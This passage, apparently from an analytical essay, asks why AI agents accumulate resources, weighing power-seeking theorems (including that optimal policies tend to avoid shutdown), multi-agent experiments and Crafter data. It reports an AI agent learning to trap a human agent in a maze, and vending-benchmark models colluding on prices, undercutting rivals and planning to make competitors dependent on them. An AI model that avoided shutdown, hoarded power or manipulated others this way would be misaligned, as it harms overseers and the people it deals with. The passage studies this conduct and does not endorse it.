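They also prove a result about actions. If two actions lead to separate parts of the world, and the options after one include a relabelled copy of those after the other, the action that keeps more options open is optimal for at least as many reward assignments. For an agent that cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, they prove that optimal policies tend to end up in larger sets of final states. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, letting a ghost catch the player leads at once to one "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can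 still reach thousands of other final states.

### Who is uncertain

In all of these theorems, the agent knows its reward function from the start and acts optimally. The probabilities describe the uncertainty of an observer, such as an engineer predicting what a system will do without knowing its exact goal. Turner and colleagues note that the theorems hold even if the observer knows the goal, and that in that case the theorems describe how many of the goal's possible rearrangements would favour an action.

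Imagine 900 gatherers, each alone in her own copy of the valleys and certain of her payoffs. If the rope is free, about 600 of them need it to reach the valley they prefer, and the other 300 have no use for it. An observer who doesn't know their preferences should expect any given gatherer to take a rope. The theorem correctly predicts that most of them will acquire the resource, but all the rope the 600 carry is known-need stock and none of it is precautionary.

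In the precautionary argument, the agent itself is uncertain about its payoffs. Suppose a gatherer will learn which valley suits her only after snow has closed the path to the shed where the rope is kept. The average over payoffs is now her own expectation, and she takes the rope because its expected value is 1/4. If she had known her payoffs, she would have needed it in only two cases out of three.

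Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral dissertation, works out this case in general. A human knows the true reward function and tells the agent at some random time. Until then, the agent must act without knowing it. Turner proves that the agent's expected result is the sum of two parts:

- the average reward, over all the goals it might have, of the states it visits before it learns its goal; and
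- the POWER of the state in which it learns its goal, discounted for the wait.

If every state has the same average reward, only POWER matters. As a precaution, the agent should then deliberately aim to be in a state with as much POWER as possible when it learns its goal. If it learns its goal at once, it never has to act without knowing it, so it has nothing to prepare for. If it will probably never learn its goal, its best plan is to maximise the average reward. If the chance of learning the goal is the same at every step, a higher chance gives more weight to being able to pursue any goal.

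An unknown need works the same way as an unknown goal. Its effect depends on whether the gatherer learns which kind of wood she needs before or after her last chance to collect it.

An agent and an observer who use the same probabilities can still reach different answers about whether the agent will collect a resource. Suppose fetching the rope takes long enough that discounting reduces the value of everything afterwards to 70 per cent. A gatherer who doesn't yet know her payoffs expects 0.7 × 3/4, or 0.525, from fetching the rope and 0.5 from leaving now, so she fetches it. If she already knows her payoffs, the chance that fetching the rope is worthwhile is 0.7 × 2/3, or about 47 per cent, so most goals favour leaving without it. The answers differ because counting goals ignores how much is gained or lost under each one, which the agent's expectation includes. For the same reason, storing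 100 logs for a roof repair can be worthwhile even if no repair is needed in 19 winters out of 20.

An agent with a known goal can also be uncertain about its needs, because a Markov decision process allows for chance events such as storms. The optimal policy for that goal may then include a precautionary stock. The inventory rule is enough to explain such a stock, so averaging over other goals adds nothing.

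Turner also tested preparation for an unknown goal in two small grid worlds. He compared an agent that pursued only its stated reward with one that he also penalised for changing its ability to achieve randomly chosen goals. Runs lasted 20 steps, and he scored each agent as if it learned its true goal at step 10. In a world where a careless agent pushes a crate irreversibly into a corner, the penalised agent did better on 780 of 1,000 random goals. In a world where the danger was bumping into a pacing human, it did better on only 493, although its average score was slightly higher. These results show that keeping options open can help an agent that learns its goal late. They aren't evidence of stockpiling, because the penalty applied to gaining abilities as well as to losing them.

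### Resources as general means

Turner and colleagues represent goals as rewards for states. Tarsney instead uses decision trees, in which an agent's choices and chance events lead to one of a finite number of outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility. He calls it a random agent if its utilities come from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of preferences, and assigns zero probability to complete indifference. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over the outcomes.

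His first proposition is that a random agent is more likely than not to make a choice that adds possibilities without removing any. For the gatherer, taking the rope is such a choice if it requires giving up nothing else. Two-thirds of random agents strictly prefer to have the rope, and the rest are indifferent. If the indifferent agents toss a coin, five out of six of all agents will take it.

The second proposition is stronger and applies more directly to resources. Suppose that an agent can choose any one of three outcomes and achieve it half the time, with the other two equally likely otherwise. With more money, energy or computing power, it could achieve its chosen outcome 80 per cent of the time. The resource helps whichever outcome it prefers. In Tarsney's terms, the old range of probabilities lies strictly inside the new one, and he proves that a random agent will then choose the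 wider range with probability 1. It will also accept a small enough loss or risk to get it. He adds that treating money or energy as useful for *any* end involves "quite a bit of idealization".

The propositions also cover sets of outcomes that match only after relabelling. A random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set, and strictly more likely if a relabelled copy of the smaller set lies strictly inside the larger one. But Tarsney's fifth proposition is that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

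An example with three outcomes illustrates his proof. One resource lets the agent eliminate any one outcome and leaves the other two equally likely. A second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/5 and leaves the others at 1/5 each. An agent that values two of the outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 has an expected utility of 1 with the first resource and 4/5 with the second. An agent that values only one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 gets 1/2 and 3/5. Firewood and a sledge differ in much the same way, since firewood prevents the worst outcome and a sledge makes the best one more likely. We can't predict which resource an agent will collect without knowing which kind of goal is more common.

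Tarsney's agents, like those of Turner and colleagues, know their own preferences. The random distribution represents the predictor's ignorance of those preferences. The propositions therefore support the view that resources are useful for many goals, but they don't show that any agent collects resources because it is uncertain.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, as quoted by Tarsney, objects that some definitions make the usefulness of power trivial: if power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrifice, it obviously helps to have it. Tarsney accepts that his first two propositions are elementary, but replies that they still have consequences, such as that an agent will be willing to give something up for power. He also concedes that real options rarely meet the propositions' conditions, because almost every choice rules something out. This applies to stockpiling,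 since carrying a log home uses time and strength that the gatherer could have spent on something else.

### From options to stockpiles

Time raises a similar problem for the theorems. An agent that wants only the nearest valley gains nothing from a rope and loses the time spent fetching one. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only one-third of goals. The first state gives access to an additional final state, but going to the first state is a detour for goals that don't need that access.

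They reply that the difficulty disappears at a fork, where each branch leads to its own set of final states and the agent can't go back. Choosing the branch with the larger set then tends to be optimal for an agent that maximises average reward, and it also gives more POWER. They think such forks are fairly common in worlds with irreversible actions. But a gatherer who leaves a log in the forest can normally return for it the next day, and she faces a fork only when, for example, snow is about to close the path.

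There is a more serious gap between avoiding shutdown and accumulating resources. Turner and colleagues prove results about avoiding shutdown, then extrapolate from them to conjecture that optimal policies with a discount factor near 1 tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Thorstad objects that they give little argument for this step. Even if an agent needs resources to keep its options open, he replies, this again doesn't settle how far it would pursue them. An agent can survive, and so keep many final states within reach, while holding very little. To derive stockpiling, one would need to show that additional units open up further possibilities, that they do so for enough goals, and that the gain outweighs what the agent gives up to collect them.

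Thorstad also questions whether counting states is a good way to count possibilities. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. A defender could accept this, but then designers could make agents safe by offering them a Dreamland. Alternatively, the defender could reply that a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, but then we could predict little about what the agent will do from the number of states.

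The objection applies to stocks too. Suppose the gatherer can throw logs away but can't get more. With three logs, she can end up with three, two, one or none, while with no logs she can only end up with none. If these endings have independent, uniform payoffs and she is very patient, her POWER is 4/5 with three logs and 1/2 with none. But this gain comes partly from including goals such as finishing the winter with exactly two logs. If her only goal is to keep warm, the logs' value depends on how much heat she may need, and being able to end up with more different numbers of logs adds nothing by itself.

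Thorstad also argues that rearranging an agent's rewards reveals little about how that agent will behave. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values of these outcomes would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Similarly, training may make some goals much more likely than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements are more likely in practice and that designers try to choose good rewards, but say it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner's dissertation extends the results beyond optimal agents to many other ways of making decisions, but one would still need to know which goals training tends to produce.

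Learning agents may also fail to discover what a resource is for. Turner and colleagues describe a world with five final states, two of which an untrained agent is extremely unlikely to find. If payoffs are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, an agent that knows how to reach only the other three states can expect a payoff of 3/4, compared with 5/6 for one that can reach all five. A resource that gave access only to the two undiscovered states would add to POWER as they define it, but this agent would have no reason to collect it.

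Gallow's main argument, as Thorstad reports it, is that modest constraints on what an agent might desire leave few goals instrumentally convergent. Gallow finds that capable agents may tend to preserve their options, but argues that disempowering humans could reduce those options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. A solitary agent doesn't have this reason for restraint. Gallow also distinguishes tending to keep options open from tending to make them as likely as possible to stay open, a distinction that applies even to an agent who is alone. A gatherer might avoid burning her last long beam but not store a second one in case the first rots.

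## The case that rivals drive accumulation

The theorems give a lone agent a reason to keep its options open, but it can often do so without holding anything. The competing explanation is that the presence of other agents makes a useful resource worth taking now. Jacob Stavrianos, who worked with Turner on extending POWER to several agents, starts from the intuition that most sufficiently advanced agents will "fight over resources", but adds that it was unclear how to formalise this. The case is easier to examine with a second gatherer in the valley.

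### Taking before others do

Suppose a single tree stands within reach. It would yield 10 logs this autumn or 12 next autumn, and neither gatherer will need the wood before then. A gatherer living alone would leave it standing, because it would keep growing and, unlike a woodpile, take up no space in the cabin.

If two gatherers both wait, they share 12 logs and get six each. If only one fells the tree now, she gets all 10, and if both do, they get five each. Each gatherer therefore does better by felling now, whether the other waits (10 logs instead of six) or not (five instead of none). They end up with five logs each, although they would have had six if both had waited. Economists call this a tragedy of the commons. More neighbours make the problem worse, because ten gatherers who waited would get only 1.2 logs each.

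Neither gatherer is uncertain, since each knows what she will need and can predict what the other will do. The wood in their cabins is stock for known needs, but they hold it a year early because each has a rival.

### Guarding the pile

A neighbour may also want the wood the gatherer has already carried home. If she needs 100 logs in spring and expects to lose a fifth of her pile to theft, she has to bring home 125. If a fence made of 15 logs would stop the thief, she has to bring home 115, and the fence will need repairs. Either way, she collects more than she would alone.

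This works only if she must have a fixed amount. If she is instead weighing one more log against its cost, the prospect of theft makes the log less attractive, so she may hold less. In the earlier example of a need between 0 and 10 units, with a shortage cost of 9 and a holding cost of 1, the best stock was nine. If guarding the store raises the holding cost to 4, the critical ratio falls from 0.9 to about 0.69 and the best stock falls to seven. Marshall's peasants responded in the same way, spending what they had because a stronger man might take it.

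### Having more than someone else

Both gatherers have so far cared only about their own supply, so each has a target stock. That target can disappear if they compete to have the most.

Suppose two people gather logs, and whoever has the larger woodpile in spring gets a better cabin. Each log takes one unit of effort to bring home and has no other use, and the better cabin is worth 50 units to either person. They toss a coin if the piles are equal. If both have 20 logs, either could have raised her chance of winning from a half to certainty with one more log, gaining 25 units for one unit of effort. If one has 21 and the other 20, the loser would have done better with 22. If the loser brings nothing, the winner needed only one log, but then the loser could have won with two. No pair of piles would leave both people satisfied.

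Neither will bring more than 50 logs, because the cabin isn't worth more than that. Below this limit, the right number for each depends on how many the other brings, so no fact about the winter would be enough to determine it. If holding logs were free, there would be no limit.

### Opponents that improve

A lone gatherer can learn from experience how long winters tend to last and then settle on how much to store, but a gatherer may never settle on an amount if the danger comes from someone who is also learning.

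Suppose that there are two gatherers, and that a larger pile lets a gatherer hire help and resist a raid. Each autumn, both aim to have 10 per cent more than the other had the year before. If they start with 100 logs each, they have about 259 each after ten years, although the winters are no colder. Each needs a larger pile every year to keep up with the other, until one of them runs out of strength or space, or stops responding to the other.

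Learning algorithms face the same difficulty when the other agents in their world are learning too.

### A rival or a storm

To see how much of this depends on rivals, suppose the gatherer will need one log tomorrow with probability r. Fetching it then would lower her payoff by 1. Storing it today lowers her payoff by 1.5, including the trip and the space the log takes up. If she needs a log and can't get one, her payoff falls by 9.

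If she is alone and the forest is reliable, waiting takes r units of effort on average, because she makes the trip only if she needs the log. Since r can never exceed 1, storing the log, which takes 1.5 units, is never worthwhile, however uncertain the need. Uncertainty lowers the average effort of waiting, since she may not have to make the trip.

Now suppose that a neighbour empties the forest overnight with probability q. If the gatherer needs a log, she will fetch it at a cost of 1 with probability 1 − q and go without at a cost of 9 with probability q. The average cost of waiting is

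r × [(1 − q) + 9q] = r(1 + 8q).

Storing pays once this exceeds 1.5. The table gives the value of q at which that happens.

| Chance that she needs the log, r | Cost of waiting with a reliable forest | Storing pays once q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/16 |
| 3/4 | 0.75 | 1/8 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1/4 |
| 1/4 | 0.25 | 5/8 |
| 1/6 or less | at most 0.17 | never |

When an agent's need is certain, a neighbour who empties the forest on one night in ten is enough to make her store a log that she would otherwise have left until tomorrow. Uncertainty about her need, however great, does not change her behaviour. This strongly supports the explanation that rivals drive accumulation.

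But every figure in the table would stay the same if a storm closed the path with the same probability q. The neighbour matters here only as a supply risk, which a solitary agent can face too. If the gatherer knew each evening whether the forest would be empty, she would store a log on one night in ten instead of every night, so nine-tenths of her stock is precautionary.

Much of what the rest of the case attributes to rivals can also happen without them. Rot can destroy a fifth of a pile just as a thief can, and increasingly harsh winters also raise the amount an agent needs. Someone who thinks rivals drive accumulation could answer that sources usually run out because of other agents, and in a crowded valley that may be right. That would make competition a common cause of stockpiling, but not a necessary one.

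Unlike the weather, a neighbour can respond to the gatherer's plans. Suppose both gatherers are certain to need a log tomorrow, and the costs are the same as before. If the neighbour plans to wait, the forest will be empty with probability 1/20. If she stores today, she thins the forest and raises that probability to 1/5.

When the neighbour waits, waiting costs the gatherer 1 + 8/20, or 1.4, so she should wait as well. When the neighbour stores, waiting costs her 1 + 8/5, or 2.6, so she should store. It is therefore stable for both to wait, at a cost of 1.4 each, or for both to store, at a cost of 1.5 each. A rumour that one of them has started to hoard could move them from waiting to storing. Panic buying in shops has the same structure. A storm can't produce this effect, because the chance of a storm doesn't depend on what anyone expects the gatherer to do. Because each neighbour responds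 to what she expects the other to do, the two can also reduce their stocks by promising each other to wait.

Relative payoffs have no counterpart in weather either. Suppose the gatherer is scored on how much better off she is than her neighbour. One log is left in the forest, and she has no use for it. Taking it would lower her own payoff by 1.5. The neighbour has an even chance of needing the log, in which case she would lose 1 by fetching it or 9 by going without it. Taking the log therefore lowers the neighbour's payoff by 4 on average, which improves the gatherer's score by 2.5. A solitary agent who took it would just lose 1.5. A log held for this reason is neither known-need nor precautionary stock, because the gatherer would take it even if she knew she would never burn it.

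Agents in a crowded world could hold larger stocks simply because of ordinary supply risk, so evidence for a distinct effect of rivals would have to involve relative payoffs or strategic responses.

### Strategic response in a maze

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied how a second agent changes POWER, the average value an optimal agent can get from a state across many possible goals. Their agents could only move or stay put in a maze of 31 cells. When a short-sighted agent was alone in the maze, POWER was highest at junctions, where the agent had the most choices for its next move, so having options was valuable even without a second agent.

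They then added a second agent. One agent, H, stood for a human and the other, A, for a powerful AI. Because they assumed an AI would learn much faster than a person, they computed H's best policies first, froze them, and then computed A's best policies against them. The two agents' goals were statistically unrelated. Each goal assigned rewards to the agents' joint positions, so H could gain or lose from A's movements even though the two could pass through each other.

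With short-sighted agents, H's POWER in one position was 0.680 when A stood in a corridor and 0.653 when A stood at a junction, so H was slightly worse off when A had more choices. Across all positions, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.54. Positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other, although neither had a goal of harming the other.

Next, Harris and simonsdsuo kept both agents but no longer let them occupy the same cell. For short-sighted agents, with a discount factor of 0.1, the correlation weakened to −0.45, because both lost POWER when they stood next to each other. For far-sighted agents, with a discount factor of 0.99, it strengthened from −0.32 to −0.45. A now had the most POWER where it could trap H in a dead-end corridor. Evidence of this option appeared fairly abruptly as the discount factor rose above about 0.9.

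The trap is a clear case of strategic response because its timing depended on whether H was inside the corridor, unlike the timing of a rockfall. The experiment is less informative about accumulation, because the maze contained nothing to collect or store. Comparing one agent with two also doesn't isolate competition, because adding the second agent changed the goals from being about one agent's position to being about both agents' positions. It also put H at a special disadvantage, since H could not adapt once A had learned to exploit it. Varying the no-overlap rule gives a cleaner comparison, but it changes how two agents can obstruct each other, not whether a second agent is present.

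### Vending machines, alone and side by side

*Vending-Bench 2* is a test from Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents run businesses. A language model operates a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on the money in its account at the end. It has to hold stock, so it must find suppliers and order goods before customers can buy them. Epoch AI's summary of the test, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*, lists adversarial suppliers and late deliveries among the difficulties. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run their own machines at the same location.

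Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results for all three models in both the solo and Arena versions. Each model started with $500. The solo figures are averages over six runs, and the three models then played four Arena games against each other.

| Model | Final balance alone | Final balance in the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
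| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

All three models ended with less money when they had competitors, as expected if the machines shared customers. But a final balance doesn't measure how much stock a model kept during the year. Two models could finish with the same balance even if one stored a week's supply and the other stored two months' supply. The money isn't evidence of precaution either, because the models are scored on it, and a model that follows its instructions will collect as much as possible with or without competitors.

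The two versions also differ in more than the number of machines. A model running alone has to make as much money as it can. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), the competing models' mission was to make more money than the others. The Arena therefore adds relative payoffs, shared customers and messages between rivals together, and any of them could cause a difference in stocks. The article also attributes Claude Opus 5's record of $11,182 to the competition, but Andon Labs lists that figure on the solo leaderboard.

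Even the solo version isn't fully solitary, because the model and its suppliers are rivals for money, though not for customers. A supplier that overcharges the model gains what the model loses. Suppliers can also go out of business. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs as saying that this forces agents to "always have a plan B". That plan could equally be a reserve of goods or a second supplier, which would reduce the need for a reserve.

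The models' conduct in the Arena is more revealing than their balances. Inc. Russia, a business publication, describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Claude also cut its price to $2.14. Each model responded to the other's last move by lowering its price, much as the gatherers responded to each other by enlarging their woodpiles.

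Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a considerable markup. A buyer for surplus goods lowers the holding cost in the inventory rule, because a leftover unit is no longer a complete loss. In the earlier table of best stocks, cutting the holding cost from 4 to 1 raised the best stock from two units to five. A competitor's shortage can therefore make a larger stock worthwhile even if that competitor takes nothing, but so can any friendly customer who wants to buy the surplus.

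Some models used supply to gain control over their competitors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5 planning to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Inc. Russia reports that Claude Opus 5 offered competitors wholesale discounts only if they kept to retail prices that suited it. A solitary agent would have no use for goods held for this purpose. These are the best examples of a motive that exists only when an agent has rivals, but they cover only what the models planned and offered. Determining whether the models stored more as a result would require data on their inventories.

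The models also knew that they were in a simulation, which can affect how much they stock as well as how honestly they behave. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers regarded the benchmark more as a source of individual observations than as a firm basis for comparing models. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report, describes a later solo test in which Claude Fable 5.2 suspected that a supplier's failure was a set-up and placed only small orders, so it didn't qualify for wholesale prices. It finished twelfth. A model may hold little stock because it distrusts the test, or order a lot because large orders are cheaper, and neither reason has much to do with rivals or uncertain needs.

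### Company without competition, and competition without a control

Seeing other agents can change an agent's behaviour even when the others take nothing. In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) gave language-model agents a version of the marshmallow test, in which children could eat one sweet now or wait and get two. An agent received a reward of 1 if it ate during a simulated 20 minutes and 2 if it waited until the end. Agents saw only their own history in the isolated condition, but also saw what their peers had done in the broadcast condition.

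Over 19,200 runs, 76.3 per cent of isolated agents waited to the end, compared with 75.4 per cent of those who could see their peers. In a statistical model that compared agents with the same assigned personality at the same minute, the odds of eating were 22 per cent lower in isolation. Personality mattered far more, as the odds of eating were about 66 times as high for agents told to act as children as for those told to act as adults. Removing the instructions about age and craving narrowed the gap between the isolated and broadcast conditions.

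The direction of Manakina and colleagues' result fits the idea that others make an agent take things sooner, but a shrinking supply can't explain it, because each agent had its own marshmallow and a peer that ate left everyone else's reward unchanged. The study varied visibility, not competition, and tested only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Waiting for a promised reward also differs from storing something for an unknown need. Still, when a study compares lone agents with competing ones, some of the difference may come from watching others rather than from losing anything to them.

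Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents that could pick up and keep things. Four agents moved around a grid divided into quarters, and each quarter had its own type of berry. Agents could leave berries for others at sites in the centre, which were modelled on the effigies where Plains Indigenous nations left surplus goods for travellers. The agents learned with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

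Over 7,000 episodes, the number of steps the agents spent holding berries rose, levelling off after about 3,000 episodes, while the rate at which they dropped berries fell almost to zero. Nguyen and colleagues call this hoarding. They had hoped the agents would share, since exchanging berries could have made all four better off.

The reward rule can explain the behaviour without rivals. At the end of each episode, every agent received a reward that grew exponentially with the number of different berry types it had collected, minus a small penalty for each step. Dropping a berry helped only the others and brought the agent no immediate reward. An agent alone in the same grid would have had just as little reason to drop one. The number of steps spent holding berries also doesn't measure the size of a stock, because an agent that picked up a single berry early and kept it would score highly.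 Since all the runs had four agents, the experiment doesn't show whether a lone agent would have held its berries any less.

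## Crafter: materials for known recipes, and farms for uncertain food

The four berry carriers kept their berries because their reward rule gave them nothing for letting go, so rivals weren't needed to explain their behavior. The recipe explanation, the last of the three accounts of why agents accumulate, extends this reasoning to crafting games, where an agent turns raw materials into tools by fixed recipes. It holds that agents gather materials because a recipe requires them or because designers reward gathering them. If a pickaxe takes one log, an agent that plans to make a pickaxe fetches one log, and everything in its inventory is then known-need stock.

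Recipes specify quantities, so we can use them to predict how much an agent will collect and when it will stop. To explain the same behaviour as precaution, we would also have to assume that the agent had learned how uncertain its needs were and kept a surplus of materials to match that uncertainty.

Gathering more materials than the recipes require doesn't by itself refute the recipe explanation. An agent may die before it uses what it has gathered, or pick up materials that happen to lie in its way. It may keep collecting out of a habit that training once rewarded, like the agent that gathered keys and ignored the chests. The recipe explanation would be doubtful if the surplus grew when needs became harder to predict, with recipes and rewards unchanged.

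### The rules of Crafter

Crafter is convenient for studying precautionary stockpiling because anyone can read its recipes, rewards and sources of randomness in the code. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced it as a simpler and faster relative of Minecraft. A single agent plays each episode on a newly generated map of 64 by 64 cells, with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The agent sees only the few cells around it and its inventory. An episode ends when the agent's health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps.

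Health, food, water and rest all start at nine and can't go higher. In version 1.8.3 of the source code that Hafner (2021) published, an agent that is awake loses a unit of food every 26 steps, a unit of water every 21 and a unit of rest every 31. Nine units of food therefore last 234 steps. Once food, water or rest reaches zero, the agent loses a health point about every 16 steps.

The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, placing a table, eating a cow and waking up after a sleep. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each one in an episode. It also gains or loses 0.1 for each health point it regains or loses. Because health starts at its maximum, these small rewards always add up to between −0.9 and 0 over an episode. Starving to death therefore reduces the agent's total reward by less than 1, unless it could still have unlocked more achievements. Once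 it has unlocked every achievement it knows how to, it has little reason to prepare for future hunger.

The paper lists which materials each tool needs, and the code adds the quantities.

| Item | Materials used | What must be next to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 2 wood | |
| Wood pickaxe, wood sword | 1 wood each | Table |
| Stone pickaxe, stone sword | 1 wood and 1 stone each | Table |
| Furnace | 4 stone | |
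| Iron pickaxe, iron sword | 1 wood, 1 coal and 1 iron each | Table and furnace |

Mining stone or coal takes a wood pickaxe, mining iron takes a stone one, and mining a diamond takes an iron one. An agent that unlocks all 22 achievements with one table and one furnace uses eight logs, seven stones, two pieces of coal and two of iron. It can carry up to nine of each, so even an agent that left the forest with a full load of logs might already have a planned use for eight of them.

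### Which needs are uncertain

An agent can keep a precautionary stock of a resource only if it can store the resource and doesn't know how much it will need or be able to find. Crafter's resources differ in both respects.

| Resource | Where the agent can keep it | What it is for | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, iron | Inventory | Iron tools | Where to find it |
| Wood | Inventory | Tables and tools | How many tables the agent will need |
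| Stone | Inventory | Tools, furnaces, walls and bridges | When it will need walls and bridges, and how large |
| Water | Its own body | Thirst | Where the lakes are |
| Food | Its own body, or a field | Hunger | When it will find the next cow |

Coal and iron fit the recipe explanation best, since they are used only to make the two iron tools. Wood fits slightly less well because a recipe sets how much wood a table takes, but not how many tables the agent will need. The agent can't pick up a table once it's placed, so if it finds iron far from its first table, it may need two more logs to build another. A skeleton's arrow also destroys any table or furnace it hits. An agent that carried two spare logs into the mountains for these reasons would be holding a small precautionary stock.

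Stone is the material least tied to recipes. The agent can drop a block into water or lava to make a crossing, put one in the path of an arrow, or wall itself in for the night. Walling itself in takes four blocks on open grass but perhaps only one in a tunnel. Zombies take two health points per hit from an agent that is awake and seven from one that is asleep, so being a block short can be very dangerous. Stone doesn't decay, carrying it has no penalty, and the same kind of block serves all these purposes. These are good conditions for a reserve under the inventory rule.

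Hunger increases at a nearly fixed rate, so the uncertainty about food is mainly in the supply. The code divides the map into squares of up to 12 by 12 cells. If a grassy square has no cows, there is a 1 per cent chance every ten steps that one appears, so an empty square takes about 1,000 steps on average to recover. The game also removes cows at random from squares that have too many, if the agent isn't close by. A cow left for later may therefore be gone when the agent returns, even though no other agent competes for it.

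The agent can't carry meat. Killing a cow immediately gives it six units of food, and anything above the maximum of nine is wasted. The agent can still prepare a little by eating before it is hungry, much as an animal puts on fat. It could also shut a cow in with stones, which cows can't cross, though Hafner doesn't report an agent doing so. Water needs even less planning, because lakes never run dry and an agent that remembers where one is can go back.

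The game's designer provided only one way to store food, which is to grow plants. Searching a patch of grass has a 10 per cent chance of yielding a sapling, which the agent can plant on any grass cell. The plant ripens after 300 steps, provides four units of food when the agent eats it, and then begins to grow again. A ripe plant stays ripe indefinitely if the agent leaves it alone, so each one serves as four units of stored food.

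A cow, zombie or skeleton that stands beside a plant destroys it. The plant grows only while the agent is within 17 cells of it, because the game updates only what is near the player. A sapling takes 300 steps to ripen, which is longer than a full stomach lasts, so the agent has to plant well before it is hungry.

### What the scores count

Researchers usually report how often an agent unlocks each achievement. If sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which it unlocks achievement i at least once, its Crafter score is

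S = exp[(1/22) × Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)] − 1.

Under this formula, making a rare achievement slightly more frequent raises the score more than making a common one even more frequent. The score doesn't depend on how much an agent collects. An agent that collects one log per episode gets the same credit for wood as one that collects 50, so the score can't be used to tell whether an agent gathered a surplus.

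The separate success rates are more useful, especially those for planting and eating. Hafner trained several agents for a million steps each. DreamerV2 learns a model of the game and uses it to plan, while PPO and Rainbow learn without one.

| Player | Crafter score | Episodes in which it planted a sapling | Episodes in which it ate a plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 50.5% | 24.0% | 8.0% |
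| DreamerV2 | 10.0% | 84.4% | 0.1% |
| PPO | 4.6% | 65.0% | 0.0% |
| Rainbow | 4.3% | 94.2% | 0.0% |
| Random actions | 1.6% | 44.6% | 0.0% |

The trained agents planted saplings in most episodes and almost never ate what they had planted. The recipe explanation predicts this, because planting a sapling earns a reward of 1 whether or not it ever produces food. Food can't have been the reason, since hardly any of these agents had ever harvested food from a plant. People planted much less often, but they ate a plant in a third of the games in which they planted one.

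Hafner also trained RND and Plan2Explore agents without any reward from the game. RND seeks out unfamiliar images, and Plan2Explore seeks out experiences that it expects to improve its model of the world. RND collected wood in 49.6 per cent of episodes, twice as often as an agent that acted at random, and placed a table in 16.7 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent for the random agent. Curiosity can therefore lead agents to gather materials too. This counts against a strict version of the recipe explanation, but it doesn't support the precautionary one.

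Later agents have scored higher. The scoreboard Hafner keeps with the code has entries up to 2023, and the best agent on it that learned from the ordinary reward within a million steps scored 19.4 per cent. SPRING, which used a language model given a description of the scene and the text of Hafner's paper, reached 27.3 per cent. These scores are based on the achievements an agent unlocks, so they don't show whether better agents also keep larger reserves.

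### What people gathered in a hundred games

Hafner gave five expert players the instructions and several hours of practice, then recorded 100 of their games. The files that come with the code show how many times the player collected, placed and made each thing in every game. The most a player can have had left at the end of a game is what they collected minus what they used in recipes and placed as blocks.

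| Material | Collected in 100 games | Used | Left over, at most | Share left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 1,014 | 624 | 390 | 38% |
| Stone | 1,613 | 726 | 887 | 55% |
| Coal | 254 | 53 | 201 | 79% |

The subtraction seems sound, because no player used more of a material than they collected, and in 13 games exactly zero wood was left over. In the other 87 games, the players collected more wood than they used. On average, they gathered about ten logs and used about six.

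These leftovers don't show precautionary stockpiling. Players left a larger share of coal unused than of any other material, although coal has the fewest uses. Making both iron tools takes two pieces, yet in 42 games the players mined more than two. They had no uncertain need for coal to prepare for. They may have mined it because it was in the way and took only one action, and most of them never made an iron tool because they died or stopped too early. If these causes can leave four-fifths of the coal unused, they can easily explain the leftover wood.

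The figures for stone also overstate what the players kept. The game keeps counting mined stones when the inventory is full, although the extra ones disappear. In 31 games, players mined over nine more stones than they used, but nine is the most that anyone can carry. One player mined 84 stones and used 26. Players who mine this much are probably digging tunnels, since each block they remove leaves a path.

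Of the 726 stones that players used, they placed 433 as blocks, although only the first block in each game counts towards an achievement. So most of the stone they used went to a purpose for which no recipe sets an amount. This contradicts the simplest version of the recipe explanation, that players use materials only for recipes and milestones. But it doesn't show that players held stone in reserve, because a player in a cave can mine a block and place it a moment later.

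Telling these apart would require knowing how many stones people were carrying when they left the mountains or when night fell. Hafner's recording tool can save the whole inventory at every step, but the paper and the published totals don't include these counts. Even if people did keep a reserve in these games, that would be evidence only about players who knew the rules, not about agents that had learned by trial and error.

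### The sapling plantations

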